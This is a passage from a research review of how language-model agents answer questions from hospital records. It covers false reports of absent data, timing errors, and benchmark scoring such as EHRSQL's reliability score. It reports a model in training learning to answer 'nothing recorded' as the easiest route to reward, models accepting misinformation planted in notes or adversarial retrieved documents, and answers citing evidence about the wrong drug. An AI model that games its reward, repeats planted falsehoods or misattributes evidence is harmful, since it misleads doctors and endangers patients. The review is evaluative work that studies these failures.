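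In the respiratory-rate case, the agent searched under code 9279-1 instead of MIMIC's own code, 220210, and reported no such measurement, although a nurse had recorded a rate of 21 at 02:00. The agent that missed the famotidine order had fetched all 77 of the patient's drug orders, but its code didn't follow the links from the orders to the drug names.

The fourth question was whether a patient had received a certain ultrasound-guided treatment during the first hospital visit. A single-step agent used its only call to find the visit, so it couldn't look up the procedures. It replied that it couldn't find the treatment, although the patient had received it.

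The other two examples are overcounts. One agent counted an outpatient appointment as a hospital stay, and another counted a test because its name contained the word "hemoglobin". These six cases are illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how common false absences are. But all three examples of failed retrieval ended in a false absence. This is to be expected, because a search with the wrong code or type usually returns an empty list and no error message. The model then reports the list's length, 0, as a fact about the patient.

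When a system wrongly reports that a patient's record has no matching entries, the doctor has no row to check and can notice the error only if the answer seems odd. Zero ostomy outputs in four weeks might raise suspicion, because a bag that stays empty can mean a blocked bowel, but zero orders for a stomach drug would not.

### When the correct answer is "none recorded"

Agents also make the opposite mistake and report something when the record holds nothing. Single-step agents correctly answered 23% of the questions with no matching data when they had the fixed tool, 41% with a query string and 55% with the fixed tool and code. Multi-step agents correctly answered 9% without code and 74% with it.

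A wrong answer to an empty question either claims something that isn't in the database or fails to give a usable answer, and the published scores don't separate the two. The rate of false claims on these questions was therefore at most 26% for the best design and 91% for the worst. The true rate for the worst is probably much lower, since many of its attempts may have failed when the input overflowed. Not every false claim is an invention, because an agent can also mistake a real row for the one it needs.

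The correct answers are also suspect. The agent that wrote query strings found the right resources for only 9% of the measurement questions, and a search that nearly always returns nothing will give the right answer whenever there is nothing to find. A program that answered "none recorded" to every question without looking at any data would be right about 24% of the time, more often than o4-mini with the fixed tool and no code, in one step or several.

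In *PatientFlowSynth*, Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found newer models giving correct answers for this wrong reason. They made several versions of the same synthetic patient's chart and asked the same question about each, for example whether the patient had received a vaccine at the latest completed visit. One version recorded the vaccine as given, one recorded it as not given, one had both entries, and one had neither, so its correct label was "insufficient evidence". To answer, the agent first had to find the visit, and FHIR marks a completed visit as "finished", not "completed".

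When Cuturrufo and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna about the word "finished", the share of fully correct attempts rose from 41% to 51%. A fully correct attempt needed the right labels, exactly the right citations and a complete search. But on the 900 cases with missing evidence, the share of correct labels fell from 49% to 29%. The model found the visit in 661 of these cases without the hint and in all 900 with it. Its label went from correct to wrong in 226 cases, and in 170 of those it had found the visit only with the hint. Its accuracy hardly changed in the cases where it found the visit both times, so many of its earlier correct labels had apparently come from not finding anything.

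The same models can recognise missing evidence when they have exact rules for it. In a further test on altered MIMIC charts, Luna correctly labelled 1 of 148 cases with missing evidence when it had only the rules for searching and citing. After the researchers added a full explanation of which entries count as evidence, it labelled all 148 correctly. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, went from 0 to 148. The test measures how well the models follow supplied rules, which someone at each hospital would have to write.

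### EHRSQL and the price of a wrong answer

FHIR-AgentBench has no questions like the one about the cost of the stay, and a wrong answer costs an agent no more than declining. The 2024 EHRSQL competition changed both. Its test set had 1,167 questions about MIMIC-IV, of which 233 (20%) were unanswerable. Some of these referred to columns that don't exist, and others went beyond what SQL can do. Each of the eight teams had to submit an SQL query or decline, and the *reliability score* worked as follows:

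| What the system does | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | +1 | not possible |
| Answers wrongly | −*c* | −*c* |
| Declines | 0 | +1 |

The final score is the average over all questions, as a percentage. The organisers set the penalty *c* to 10 for the main ranking, so one mistake offset ten good decisions.

Suppose a system is given 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions. It answers 60 of the answerable ones correctly and 5 wrongly, and declines 15. It declines 18 of the unanswerable ones and answers 2. It therefore makes 78 correct decisions and 7 mistakes, and would score 78% with no penalty. With a penalty of *c* = 10 per mistake, it scores (78 − 70)/100, or 8%. A system that declined everything would score 20%, because it would correctly decline the 20 unanswerable questions.

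The competition also published scores with *c* equal to the number of questions, so that each mistake cost 100 percentage points. The winning team, from LG AI Research and the Korean university KAIST, fell from 88.17% with no penalty to −711.83%. The difference is 800 points, so the team made exactly 8 mistakes. The same calculation works for the others:

| Team | Good decisions | Mistakes | Score with *c* = 10 |
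|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research & KAIST | 88.2% | 8 | 81.3% |
| PromptMind | 82.6% | 9 | 74.9% |
| KU-DMIS | 72.1% | 15 | 59.2% |
| AIRI NLP | 68.9% | 29 | 44.0% |
| Project PRIMUS | 14.1% | 849 | −713.4% |
| Declining everything | 20.0% | 0 | 20.0% |

The winner declined about 130 questions that it could have answered, and about 1% of the answers it gave were wrong. PromptMind got a similar result by running three models and answering only when all three agreed.

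Lee, Kweon and colleagues stress that no team had a positive score under the harshest penalty and conclude that the systems are far from completely reliable. That seems severe for 8 mistakes in 1,167 questions. A better reason for caution is that the teams had over 5,000 training questions, and 100 of the 134 answerable question types in the test also appeared in training. The winner also used self-training, in which a model learns from labels it assigned itself. The organisers note that adapting to the test questions in this way may not be possible in live use.

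Without such preparation, the results are much worse. Song and colleagues used an earlier EHRSQL dataset and kept the question types in their held-out test separate from those used to build their system. GPT-4o, which had no special training, answered a third of the unanswerable questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its reliability score was 0.08 with a penalty of 1 and −3.02 with a penalty of 9. Declining everything would have scored 0.03. (This is lower than in the competition because only 60 of the 2,101 questions were unanswerable.)

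Their classifiers, which could stop the agent or withhold its answer, raised the score to 0.24 under the low penalty but did no better than declining every question under the high one. One could reject a question before the agent ran any queries. This also saves time, because GPT-4o averaged 3.4 steps when it made up an answer to an unanswerable question and 2.1 when it correctly declined.

### MedAgentBench

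*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could also act on a record. Two doctors wrote 300 tasks about 100 Stanford patients, whose records contained 785,207 entries in total. Half of the tasks only required the model to look something up, and half required it to change the record, for example by ordering potassium if the last result was low. The best of the 12 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 70% of the tasks, with 85% of the lookups and 54% of the actions. GPT-4o completed 64% of the tasks.

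The instructions often include the hospital's own code for the test, such as "MG" for magnesium, which makes the lookups easier than those in FHIR-AgentBench by removing the mismatch behind the missed respiratory rate. The instructions also tell the model to answer −1 if there is no magnesium result from the last 24 hours. A model whose search failed would give the same answer and get credit whenever the patient really had no recent result.

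Some answers failed only because of their format. Graders expected a bare number, so "The last HbA1C value is 5.4%" counted as wrong although 5.4 was correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash broke the required format in 54% of cases. The failure rate on this test is therefore not the rate of false statements.

*ART* (2026) uses the same test environment but separates the kinds of lookup more clearly. It reports results on 200 tasks of each kind for two older models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both retrieved single values correctly every time. They got 28% and 64% right, respectively, when they had to combine the values from a 24-hour window, and 32% and 38% when the answer depended on a threshold. These models could reliably find one row but had trouble selecting the right set of rows and calculating with them.

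### EHRStruct

In the tests so far, the model had to find the rows, but in *EHRStruct*, Yang, Zhao and Shen supplied the relevant tables with each question and tested only how well models read them. They wrote 2,200 questions across 11 tasks and tried 20 models. Half the questions are about synthetic patients and half are about real intensive care patients. Seven of the tasks need only the table: two are lookups, three combine several rows and two are arithmetic. On the synthetic patients, GPT-4.1 averaged 63% on these seven tasks and Gemini 2.5 averaged 88%. None of the nine specialised medical models scored above 33% on any of the seven.

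Even with the table in front of it, then, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer more than a third of the time. Perfect retrieval would not have helped. What did help was code. Yang and colleagues built a system called EHRMaster, in which the model plans a solution, matches the terms in its plan to the columns of the table, and then decides whether to write a program or answer directly. These are the averages over the seven tasks, in percent:

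| Model | Alone | With EHRMaster |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 27 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 88 | 98 |

With EHRMaster, the oldest of the three models did as well as the newest. Part of the gain may come from planning and column matching rather than from code, but the pattern fits the results from FHIR-AgentBench. EHRMaster helped much less with the four tasks that require medical knowledge, such as diagnosis. Most scores on those tasks remained between 54 and 69, where guessing gives 50.

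### Scores in 2026

The best models now complete nearly all the tasks in MedAgentBench. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports that training raised the success rate of the medical model Cura 1T from 84.7% to 97.3%, although one of the steps was to fix a bug in the test set-up. The released version scored 94.0%, and the best general-purpose model in the comparison scored 93.7%. Most of the base model's failures were errors in writing to the record, such as leaving out a required field in an order.

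Scores on MedAgentBench still depend heavily on the instructions. In *GRASP*, Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting completed only 45% of their test tasks from the benchmark, a lower share than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had completed on the full set a year earlier. They then had the model write short rules based on its failures, such as a reminder to filter by date, and kept a rule only if it fixed more tasks than it broke on a separate sample. With a handful of these rules, GPT-5.4 reached 85%. Its medical knowledge had not changed, so the first score mostly measured its unfamiliarity with the system.

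FHIR-AgentBench has proved harder. Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, used 424 of its questions:

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20% |
| o4-mini | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% |
| GLM-5 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 77% |

Qwen3-8B is a small open model that a hospital could run on its own computers. This comparison leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. The trained model's lead also depends on its familiarity with the one server Knorr and colleagues trained it to use, which held the records of the benchmark's 100 patients. It learned where that server stores information, and another hospital's server may store it elsewhere. Even after training, the model often failed to follow the references from drug orders to drug names, the problem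 that caused the missed famotidine.

These scores apply only when the retrieval tools work. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) pairs each of 100 FHIR-AgentBench questions with five different faults in the tools that read the record. The open model GPT-OSS answered 133 of the 500 combinations correctly. Extra instructions raised this to 175 and a dedicated safeguard raised it to 187, but the difference between those two results could be due to chance.

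Training can also teach a model to report absences. In Knorr and colleagues' experiment, the model earned a reward for each correct answer, and for 110 of the 424 test questions the correct answer was that the record contained nothing. The model first learned to give that answer, which was the easiest way to earn a reward. It later learned to find and read the entries, and got somewhat worse at those 110 questions as it did so. If a developer had stopped the training early, the model would have done well on those questions but wrongly reported that the record contained nothing on many of the others.

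## Invented and misplaced times

The agent that missed the respiratory rate recorded at 02:00 lost both the value and its time. A system can also find the right row, copy the value correctly and attach the wrong time to it. The order of events was a leading source of error in ChatEHR's summaries. Evaluations need to count timing errors separately, because a single score for whole answers would mix them with all the others.

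### Kinds of timing error

Each statement in this table is wrong about the invented patient at 10:00 on 4 March.

| Error | Statement | What the rows show |
|---|---|---|
| Invented date | "The leg infection began on 1 March." | No row says when it began |
| Too exact | "Doctors diagnosed cellulitis at 08:15 on 3 March." | Row 7 gives only the date |
| Time of another event | "The patient received vancomycin at 14:20." | Staff charted the dose at 14:20 but gave it at 11:45 |
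| Wrong order | "Creatinine had reached 1.9 before the first dose of vancomycin." | The dose came 18 hours before that result |
| Wrong duration | "The patient has been on vancomycin for two days." | The first dose was 22 hours and 15 minutes ago |
| Old finding presented as current | "The patient has a temperature of 38.6 °C." | The reading is nearly 26 hours old |

The wrong order would rule out vancomycin as the cause of the rise in creatinine, because a drug can't cause a rise that came before it. The outdated temperature could make a doctor think the antibiotic has failed. This error is also hard for a checker to catch, because row 2 does contain 38.6 °C and only the present tense is wrong.

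Scoring methods differ in which of these errors they detect. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) scores an answer separately on keeping to the right period, identifying trends and putting events in order, among other things, and then averages the scores. Moving the vancomycin dose from 11:45 to 14:20 would probably not lower the score, because the dose stays on the same day and in the same place in the sequence. A test that requires the exact time would catch the error, but it would penalize a one-minute error as much as a twelve-hour one. *Time to Revist Exact Match* (2025) warns that such tests don't distinguish acceptable errors in a medication schedule from lethal ones. A useful count would therefore give the size of each error as well as its kind.

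### What a timestamp can mean

A model that has row 6 can copy 06:00 from it, but whether 06:00 is the right answer depends on what the hospital stores in that column. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes over forty pitfalls in building prediction models from hospital data. A single blood test can have five times: when the doctor ordered it, when the sample was due, when the nurse took it, when a preliminary result came back and when the laboratory confirmed it. A positive test for bacteria often comes back more than a day after the nurse drew the blood, so a model that used the result time as the sample time would place the infection a day late.

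The right time also depends on the question. Row 6 gives 06:00 for the blood sample and 07:10 for the result's arrival. The sample time is the right one for dating the patient's kidney problem, but judging whether the staff reacted too slowly requires the arrival time, because nobody could have known the value before then. Drug tables often hold a start time and an end time, as *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) notes, so "when was the infusion?" can have two correct answers.

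Manually entered times are less exact than they look. In one of Albu and colleagues' examples, a nurse records a wound check at 10:13 and estimates that it happened at 08:20. In another, a nurse completes a task at 09:12 and records it at 11:31, but the software fills in 08:00, the start of the shift. If a model reports 08:00, its answer is grounded in the record but more than an hour off. A column with many exact hours suggests that some of its times are unreliable. Some may even belong to planned tasks that nobody carried out, so a model could report a dose that the patient never received.

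Diagnosis codes often have no timestamp, and pharmacy orders may have only a date. A prediction model usually needs a time, so researchers fill one in. Albu and colleagues suggest the end of the day as the cautious choice, or noon for drug orders if doctors write most of them in the morning. This is sensible for prediction but risky if the record is then given to a language model. If software stamped row 7 with 23:59, the model would receive an invented time that made the cellulitis diagnosis appear to come twelve hours after the first dose of the antibiotic.

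A timestamp may also show when someone last changed an entry, because few systems keep a full history of edits. Some measurements have timestamps outside the hospital stay. A few of these are normal, for example when a patient goes home before the laboratory returns a result, but a large number suggests that the dates shifted during extraction.

Albu and colleagues recommend extracting both the clinically relevant time and the time of recording. Labeling the two plainly would also help a language model. "Sample taken 06:00, result available 07:10" leaves less room for error than a row with two unlabeled times.

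### When an event happened and when someone documented it

In row 1, these two times are about fifteen years apart, so a model that used the entry time would report the old penicillin reaction as new on the morning of admission.

*VISTA Architect* (Kiiskinen, Fries and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford system that keeps the date of an event separate from the date of the document that mentions it. The system prepares patients' histories for meetings where specialists plan chest cancer treatment. Its first layer copies the record with the original timestamps, without using a language model. A language model then builds the second layer by merging repeated mentions of the same event and inferring when it took place. The researchers note that an event can predate the document by decades.

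The second layer makes it less likely that a summary will mistake the date of a note for the date of an operation. But the inferred date also comes from a language model, and once the system stores a wrong date, later summaries can all repeat it. Every event links back to its source, so a doctor who doubts a date can check it.

The system got 96.4% of 17,700 values right, covering 15 items for each of 1,180 patients. That is a good result, but it doesn't measure timing errors separately, because most of the items, such as sex, diagnosis and allergies, are not dates. One item is the date of the latest scan. Nothing suggests that all 637 mistakes were in that item, but if they were, the scan date would be wrong for more than half of the patients and the overall accuracy would still be 96.4%.

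### CliniCIRCA and the judge's matching total

*CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of timing errors. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn 52 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III into timelines. All the patients had at least one psychiatric diagnosis code, though many were in hospital for other reasons. The model split the summaries into 15,891 small events and gave each one an exact date, an approximate date or range, or a label saying that it preceded the admission or could not be dated. The only structured data the model received were the dates of birth, admission and discharge. Human reviewers, guided by two psychiatric clinicians, checked every event.

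Of the 629 errors found, 608 were about time and only seven were hallucinations. Timing errors appeared in 50 of the 52 timelines, averaging about 12 per timeline. The model almost always reported events correctly but misdated nearly 4% of them. The rules also penalised dates that were vaguer than the note allowed, so some of the 608 errors were imprecise but true.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, then judged the same events and counted 602 timing errors. That is within 1% of the human total, but the model and the reviewers often flagged different events. The reviewers had not marked 200 of the errors the model flagged. The other 400 or so were flagged by both, so the model must have missed about 200 that the reviewers marked.

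| | Judge flagged an error | Judge saw no error |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged an error | About 400 | About 200 |
| Reviewers saw no error | 200 | About 15,100 |

The judge's extra flags almost exactly offset its misses, so the totals matched even though each side disputed a third of the errors the other flagged.

Most of the judge's misses were cases in which the model gave a date based on the admission to something that predated it. The reviewers found 175 such cases, 151 concerning medications and 24 concerning facts such as the patient's age or sex, and the judge missed 169 of them. A wrong date for a patient's sex is harmless, but a wrong date for a drug can affect treatment. If a patient has taken a drug at home for years and the timeline dates it to the day of admission, a doctor may think the hospital has just started it. The doctor might then blame it for a new symptom, or stop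 it when the patient goes home.

Most of the judge's 200 extra flags were less serious. Date ranges or vague dates, for which the rules leave some room for interpretation, accounted for 136 of them. A hospital comparing two systems by this judge's totals might therefore prefer one that misdated nearly every home medication over one that only gave vague dates.

In a later step, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote summaries from the corrected timelines. This time the judge flagged far too many errors. The human reviewers upheld 39 of the 262 it reported, including errors of both fact and time.

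In this step the model received events that already had correct dates, so it is also the closest that Zhang and colleagues come to testing rows. The model made 39 errors in 52 summaries, compared with 608 timing errors when it had to work out the dates itself. Copying a date seems much easier than inferring one. The comparison is loose, since a summary leaves out many events, and the clinicians who checked the summaries had also written the rules for them.

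The study can't show how often a model would misdate rows, because discharge summaries leave many times unstated, whereas nearly every laboratory row has a time. But a model reading rows could easily repeat the mistake with home medications, because staff often enter them on the day of admission and the model may rely on the entry time.

*MIMIC-IV-Ext-22MCTS* (2025) is a collection of events that a language model extracted from discharge summaries and timed relative to admission. The model sometimes wrote "NaN" (short for "not a number") as the time, or put the event in the time column. A simple program can find and remove such errors, but it can't tell when a plausible time is wrong.

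### Wrong conclusions from the right times

A model can have the correct times in its input and still reason as if they were different. *Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures* describes a test in which language models blamed a patient's cough on enalapril, a blood-pressure drug well known for causing coughs, even though the prompt made clear that the cough had started before the treatment. Some recommended stopping the drug. The models apparently relied on the familiar link between the drug and the symptom more than on the dates.

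Such failures may be common. The 2025 paper that gave the example of amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy also tested 11 models on a range of medical tasks. Physicians audited the hallucinations that remained and attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or time, and the rest to gaps in knowledge. That figure combines causal and timing errors, which are hard to separate in a case like the cough. The paper also defines hallucination broadly, and its tasks did not involve retrieving a patient's rows. For these reasons, the figure can't be used to estimate what share of the errors in a record summary would be timing errors.

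Physicians also disagree about the type of error they see. In an exercise from the same project, seven annotators reviewed models' answers about 20 published case reports. Their agreement on the type of hallucination was only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one timeline by GPT-4o, one annotator objected that it left out a stomach operation, another objected to how it treated two doctor's visits, and a third objected that it placed findings at the wrong visit. The models also differed widely at putting events in order, with a hallucination rate of 24.6% for GPT-4o and 0.25% for o1, although both date from 2024.

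### Direct tests of timestamped rows

Very few studies have tested whether timestamped rows reduce timing errors. The closest is *Text Knows What, Tables Know When* (Kumar, Noroozizadeh and colleagues, 2026), in which several language models reconstructed the timelines of 40 hospital stays from the discharge summaries, once from the text alone and once with help from the patient's rows.

In both versions, the model first picks out the main events, such as the admission or an operation, and estimates the hours between them. It then places the smaller events around these. In the version with rows, software also searches the record for the five rows closest in meaning to each event. The model may change its estimate only if a row supports the change. If the invented patient's discharge summary gave only the first day as the start of vancomycin, the model could use row 5 to replace its guess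 with 11:45.

The researchers scored the order of the events and, separately, how close each time was to the correct one, which gave 12 comparisons between the two versions. On average, the rows improved the result in seven and worsened it in none. But only one improvement was statistically clear, in how close DeepSeek V3.2's times were, and one such result in 12 could be due to chance. The rows hardly changed how many events the models found.

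The design may also have slightly favoured models that relied on the rows. A single expert prepared the reference timeline for each stay, using both the rows and the text, and nobody measured whether a second expert would have agreed. If the expert relied on a misleading row, a model that relied on the same row would count as correct.

Rows can't correct the time of every event in a note. Kumar and colleagues found that 35.1% of the events in the text had no matching row. Symptoms are a typical example, because patients describe them and nobody measures them. The software also merges rows that have the same name and value, so fourteen identical doses of vancomycin would reach the model as one entry with fourteen times. The model would have to infer from the text which dose the summary referred to.

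All of this concerns using rows to correct notes. A system that summarises the rows themselves already has the times, so it may make fewer timing errors, or different ones. There seems to be no controlled test of such a system. There also seems to be none that counts wrong medication times, or errors in an hour-by-hour account of intensive care, with and without the rows. EHR-RAG's time score doesn't provide this evidence, because Cao and colleagues measured only predictions.

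### Temporal training and date arithmetic in code

Another approach is to train the model to handle time better. In *TIMER*, Cui, Unell and colleagues (2025) found that existing models included events from outside the period in question, misread trends and mixed up the order of events. They also found that the available questions covered patients' histories unevenly. In a benchmark written by clinicians, 55% of the questions concerned the last quarter of the patient's timeline. Questions written by a language model clustered at the beginning and the end.

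The researchers therefore generated training questions with dated evidence and varied which parts of the history they covered. Training on these questions raised scores by 7.3% on the clinicians' benchmark and by 9.2% on the researchers' own. Training questions spread evenly over the timeline worked particularly well when the test questions were spread evenly too. But both benchmarks measure the general quality of answers, so a higher score doesn't show that the model got fewer dates wrong.

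Zhang and colleagues measured dating accuracy more directly when they trained five open models on timelines generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training made four of them better at dating events than instructions or examples alone had. The fifth, Gemma 4 31B, had scored highest of the five when given a few examples, but training lowered its score from 0.80 to 0.75 out of 1. Gemini misdated home medications, and training may also have passed that error on to the five models.

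A simpler remedy is to let ordinary code calculate the dates. Laufer, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) tested this in *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions*, using instructions such as "MRI brain in two weeks". In their system, a small trained model finds the test and the time phrase and links the two. A standard Python library then works out the date, so "in two weeks" after a visit on 10 January becomes 24 January.

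The F1 score counted an instruction as correct only if both the test and the date were right. The system with code scored 0.997 overall and 0.986 on kinds of tests absent from its training data. GPT-4o mini, which wrote the dates itself, scored 0.53. Llama 3 8B scored between 0.51 and 0.57, although it had been trained for the task. Both models nearly always named the right test, so their errors were mainly in the date or in matching it to the test.

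The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because the notes were synthetic, current models are much stronger than these two, and neither model could run code. A strict test may also mark a reasonable reading as wrong, since "in three months" can mean 90 days or the same day of the month three months later. But exact arithmetic takes very little compute, and when a date is wrong, a developer can see whether the error was in the phrase or in the calculation.

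Rows suit this method well because their times are already in a form that code can use. For the invented patient, the time since the first dose of vancomycin takes three lines:

```python
now = datetime(2026, 3, 4, 10, 0)
first_dose = datetime(2026, 3, 3, 11, 45)   # row 5, "happened"
print(now - first_dose)                     # 22:15:00
```

The code will always subtract correctly, but someone still has to choose which time column it uses. If it used the "entered" time of 14:20, it would print 19:40:00, which is off by two hours and thirty-five minutes even though it is given to the second.

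## When the retrieved evidence is wrong or about something else

A model can copy a retrieved row correctly and still mislead the doctor, because the evidence may be wrong or irrelevant. An entry may be false, or a note and a row may give different times for the same dose. The search may also return accurate information about another drug, hospital stay or patient. Claim-level checking can miss all of these problems because it only compares the model's text with the evidence.

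### Notes and rows that disagree

Suppose a nurse's note on the invented patient reads "vancomycin started 10:30", but row 5 gives 11:45. A summary that repeats 10:30 would be marked inaccurate by a checker that uses the rows but grounded by one that uses the notes.

*EHRCon* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) studied such conflicts by comparing 105 MIMIC-III notes with the hospital's tables. It checked 4,101 entities, meaning things named in a note that a table could also hold, such as a drug or a test. Most of the comparisons were simple, such as checking whether a white-cell count of 10.0 in the note was also in the table.

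*Towards Error-Free EHRs*, largely by the same team, made the comparisons harder. Its dataset, EHR-ReasonCon, has 8,042 entities from 105 notes, checked against 14 tables. If a note mentions anemia, the annotator has to find the hemoglobin results and decide whether they are low enough. Two annotators labelled each note independently and then resolved their disagreements, consulting physicians on difficult cases. They left out past history and future plans, which the tables mostly don't cover.

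| Type of note | Entities | Inconsistent with the tables | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 3,497 | 1,456 | 42% |
| Physicians' notes | 2,841 | 453 | 16% |
| Nurses' notes | 1,704 | 286 | 17% |
| All | 8,042 | 2,195 | 27% |

In about half of the inconsistent cases that make up the 27%, the tables had no evidence for what the note described. In the other half, roughly 14% of all entities, a row existed but differed from the note. These conflicts most often involved time (50%), followed by values (31%). More than four-fifths involved only one column, so the note and the row might agree on the drug and the dose but not on when the patient received it.

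These figures don't show whether the note or the table was wrong. A nurse may have written the right time in the note and accepted the software's default time in the table. The figures also come from a small number of notes in one hospital's data, so the rate could be quite different elsewhere.

#### How well software finds the conflicts

The same researchers built EHR-Inspector to find such disagreements automatically. It splits a note into segments, turns phrases such as "postoperative day 3" into dates, extracts the entities, and drops those about the past or future. A language model then uses tools to search the tables, and labels each remaining entity as consistent or inconsistent.

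EHR-Inspector performed best with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the more lenient of two scoring methods, it found and correctly labelled between 73% and 80% of the entities, depending on the type of note. About 72% of the entities it picked out had the right label. With the same model, CheckEHR, the SQL-based system from the EHRCon project, found and correctly labelled 28% to 49% of the entities. With the small open model GPT-OSS 20B, EHR-Inspector found and correctly labelled at most 30%.

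These scores cover all entities, most of which are consistent. A program that identified every entity and labeled them all consistent would be right 73% of the time without finding a single conflict. Identifying every entity is hard, so EHR-Inspector's scores are still respectable, but a hospital can't tell from them how many of the 2,195 inconsistencies the system caught.

Every model's most common mistake was reaching a verdict before collecting enough evidence. In a system that answers doctors' questions, stopping early could produce a false report that something is absent from the record. The tools for searching by time and condition were the most useful. Removing them lowered F1 from 75 to 71, while removing the tools that match names to table entries raised it slightly.

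EHR-Inspector also had an easier task than a system that writes summaries, because it was told to look for disagreements. The experiment doesn't show what a model would write if it received both 10:30 and 11:45 without being asked to compare them. Ideally it would report both times and the source of each.

### A false detail in the input

If the only entry about something is false, there is nothing to compare it with. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a test by Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the New York hospital group. They gave language models fictional patient cases, each containing one made-up disease, symptom or test. They then repeated the test with a one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate.

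*AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (Medical Economics, 2025) describes a test of six models using 300 cases. A response counted as a hallucination if it endorsed an invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. This differs from the definition used so far, under which a claim that repeats a false entry counts as grounded.

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar, later test on GPT-5. The table shows how often the models accepted the false detail.

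| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, one of the six | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5, tested later | 65% | 8% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without the warning and much better with it. It could evidently detect most of the inventions but usually didn't flag them unless warned. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so current models may behave differently.

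The warning may also lead models to treat true details as suspect, but this test can't measure how often, because every case contained a false detail. Leaving out the invented detail also counted as a success, so a model that ignored every unusual finding would have had a perfect score. In a summary of a real patient's record, that model would leave out important facts.

#### How far the result applies to retrieved rows

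In these experiments, the false detail was in the prompt and no search took place. That difference may be small, because a retrieved row also reaches the model as text in its input. The kind of falsehood matters more. A made-up disease appears in no textbook, so a model with good medical knowledge has some basis for detecting it. A false row usually names something real, such as a penicillin allergy that a clerk entered for the wrong patient. A model can't detect that error from medical knowledge, and a general warning wouldn't identify which of the seven rows is wrong.

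Some false rows are easier to catch. A creatinine of 19 the day after a result of 1.1 is probably a misplaced decimal point. Other rows may also contradict the false one, as when a patient with a supposed penicillin allergy took amoxicillin last year without a reaction. The review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* classes the 300-case experiment as unlike real-world use because the misinformation was deliberate. The experiment's percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would repeat a false row in practice.

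In a second experiment by Omar's group, two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of several real discharge notes from MIMIC. In the example in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. The researchers also used health myths from social media. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, they explicitly asked 20 models to identify anything medically incorrect.

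The models accepted almost 47% of the false claims in hospital notes and 9% of those in Reddit posts, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The comparison doesn't quite prove this, because the claims also differed. The social-media myths included the use of rectal garlic, which is easier to reject than a recommendation to avoid citrus before a blood test.

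Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. A hospital that chooses a small model to keep patient data on its own computers may therefore face a greater risk that the model will accept false entries.

Neither experiment included retrieval. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) did, using health documents instead of patient records. These are the scores of three models on neutrally worded questions, in percent:

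| Model | No documents | Helpful documents | Harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 86 | 93 | 62 |
| Phi-4 | 95 | 93 | 64 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 91 | 91 | 58 |

Helpful documents raised scores only slightly because the models already did well without them, while harmful documents lowered scores by 24 to 33 points. The models evidently changed many correct answers to wrong ones when the documents contradicted them. A model has no prior knowledge of a patient's records to check a false entry against, so it would probably repeat the entry even more readily.

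### True evidence about something else

Evidence can also be true and correctly copied but irrelevant. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026), a preprint from the medical AI company Lunit, examines answers that present evidence about one drug as if it concerned another.

Suppose a doctor asks how well cefazolin works for cellulitis, and the search returns a trial of ceftriaxone, a related antibiotic, in which 170 of 200 patients recovered. The model replies: "Cefazolin is a reasonable choice. In a trial of 200 patients, 85% recovered." It cites the trial. This invented answer would do well on the usual checks:

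| Check | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | The cited document exists and the search returned it | Pass |
| Faithfulness | The document supports the statement that 85% of 200 patients recovered | Pass |
| Attribution | The trial tested cefazolin | Fail |

Splitting the answer into atomic claims could make the error harder to see. The claim "In a trial of 200 patients, 85% recovered" is true but no longer names the drug. A good splitter would restore the name, but it would have to infer from the previous sentence that the claim refers to cefazolin.

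Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models on a benchmark that systematically varied the conditions. Under the most adversarial conditions, the rate of deceptive grounding ranged from 8% to 87% across models. Extra training on medical text didn't protect against it, and models with such training reached rates of up to 86.7%.

These are worst-case figures. For an estimate closer to normal use, the researchers tested a working retrieval system on 740 drug-disease pairs. They found deceptive grounding in 7.8% of cases overall and in 13.6% of those involving recently approved drugs. New drugs have fewer publications, so a search is probably more likely to return evidence about older, related drugs.

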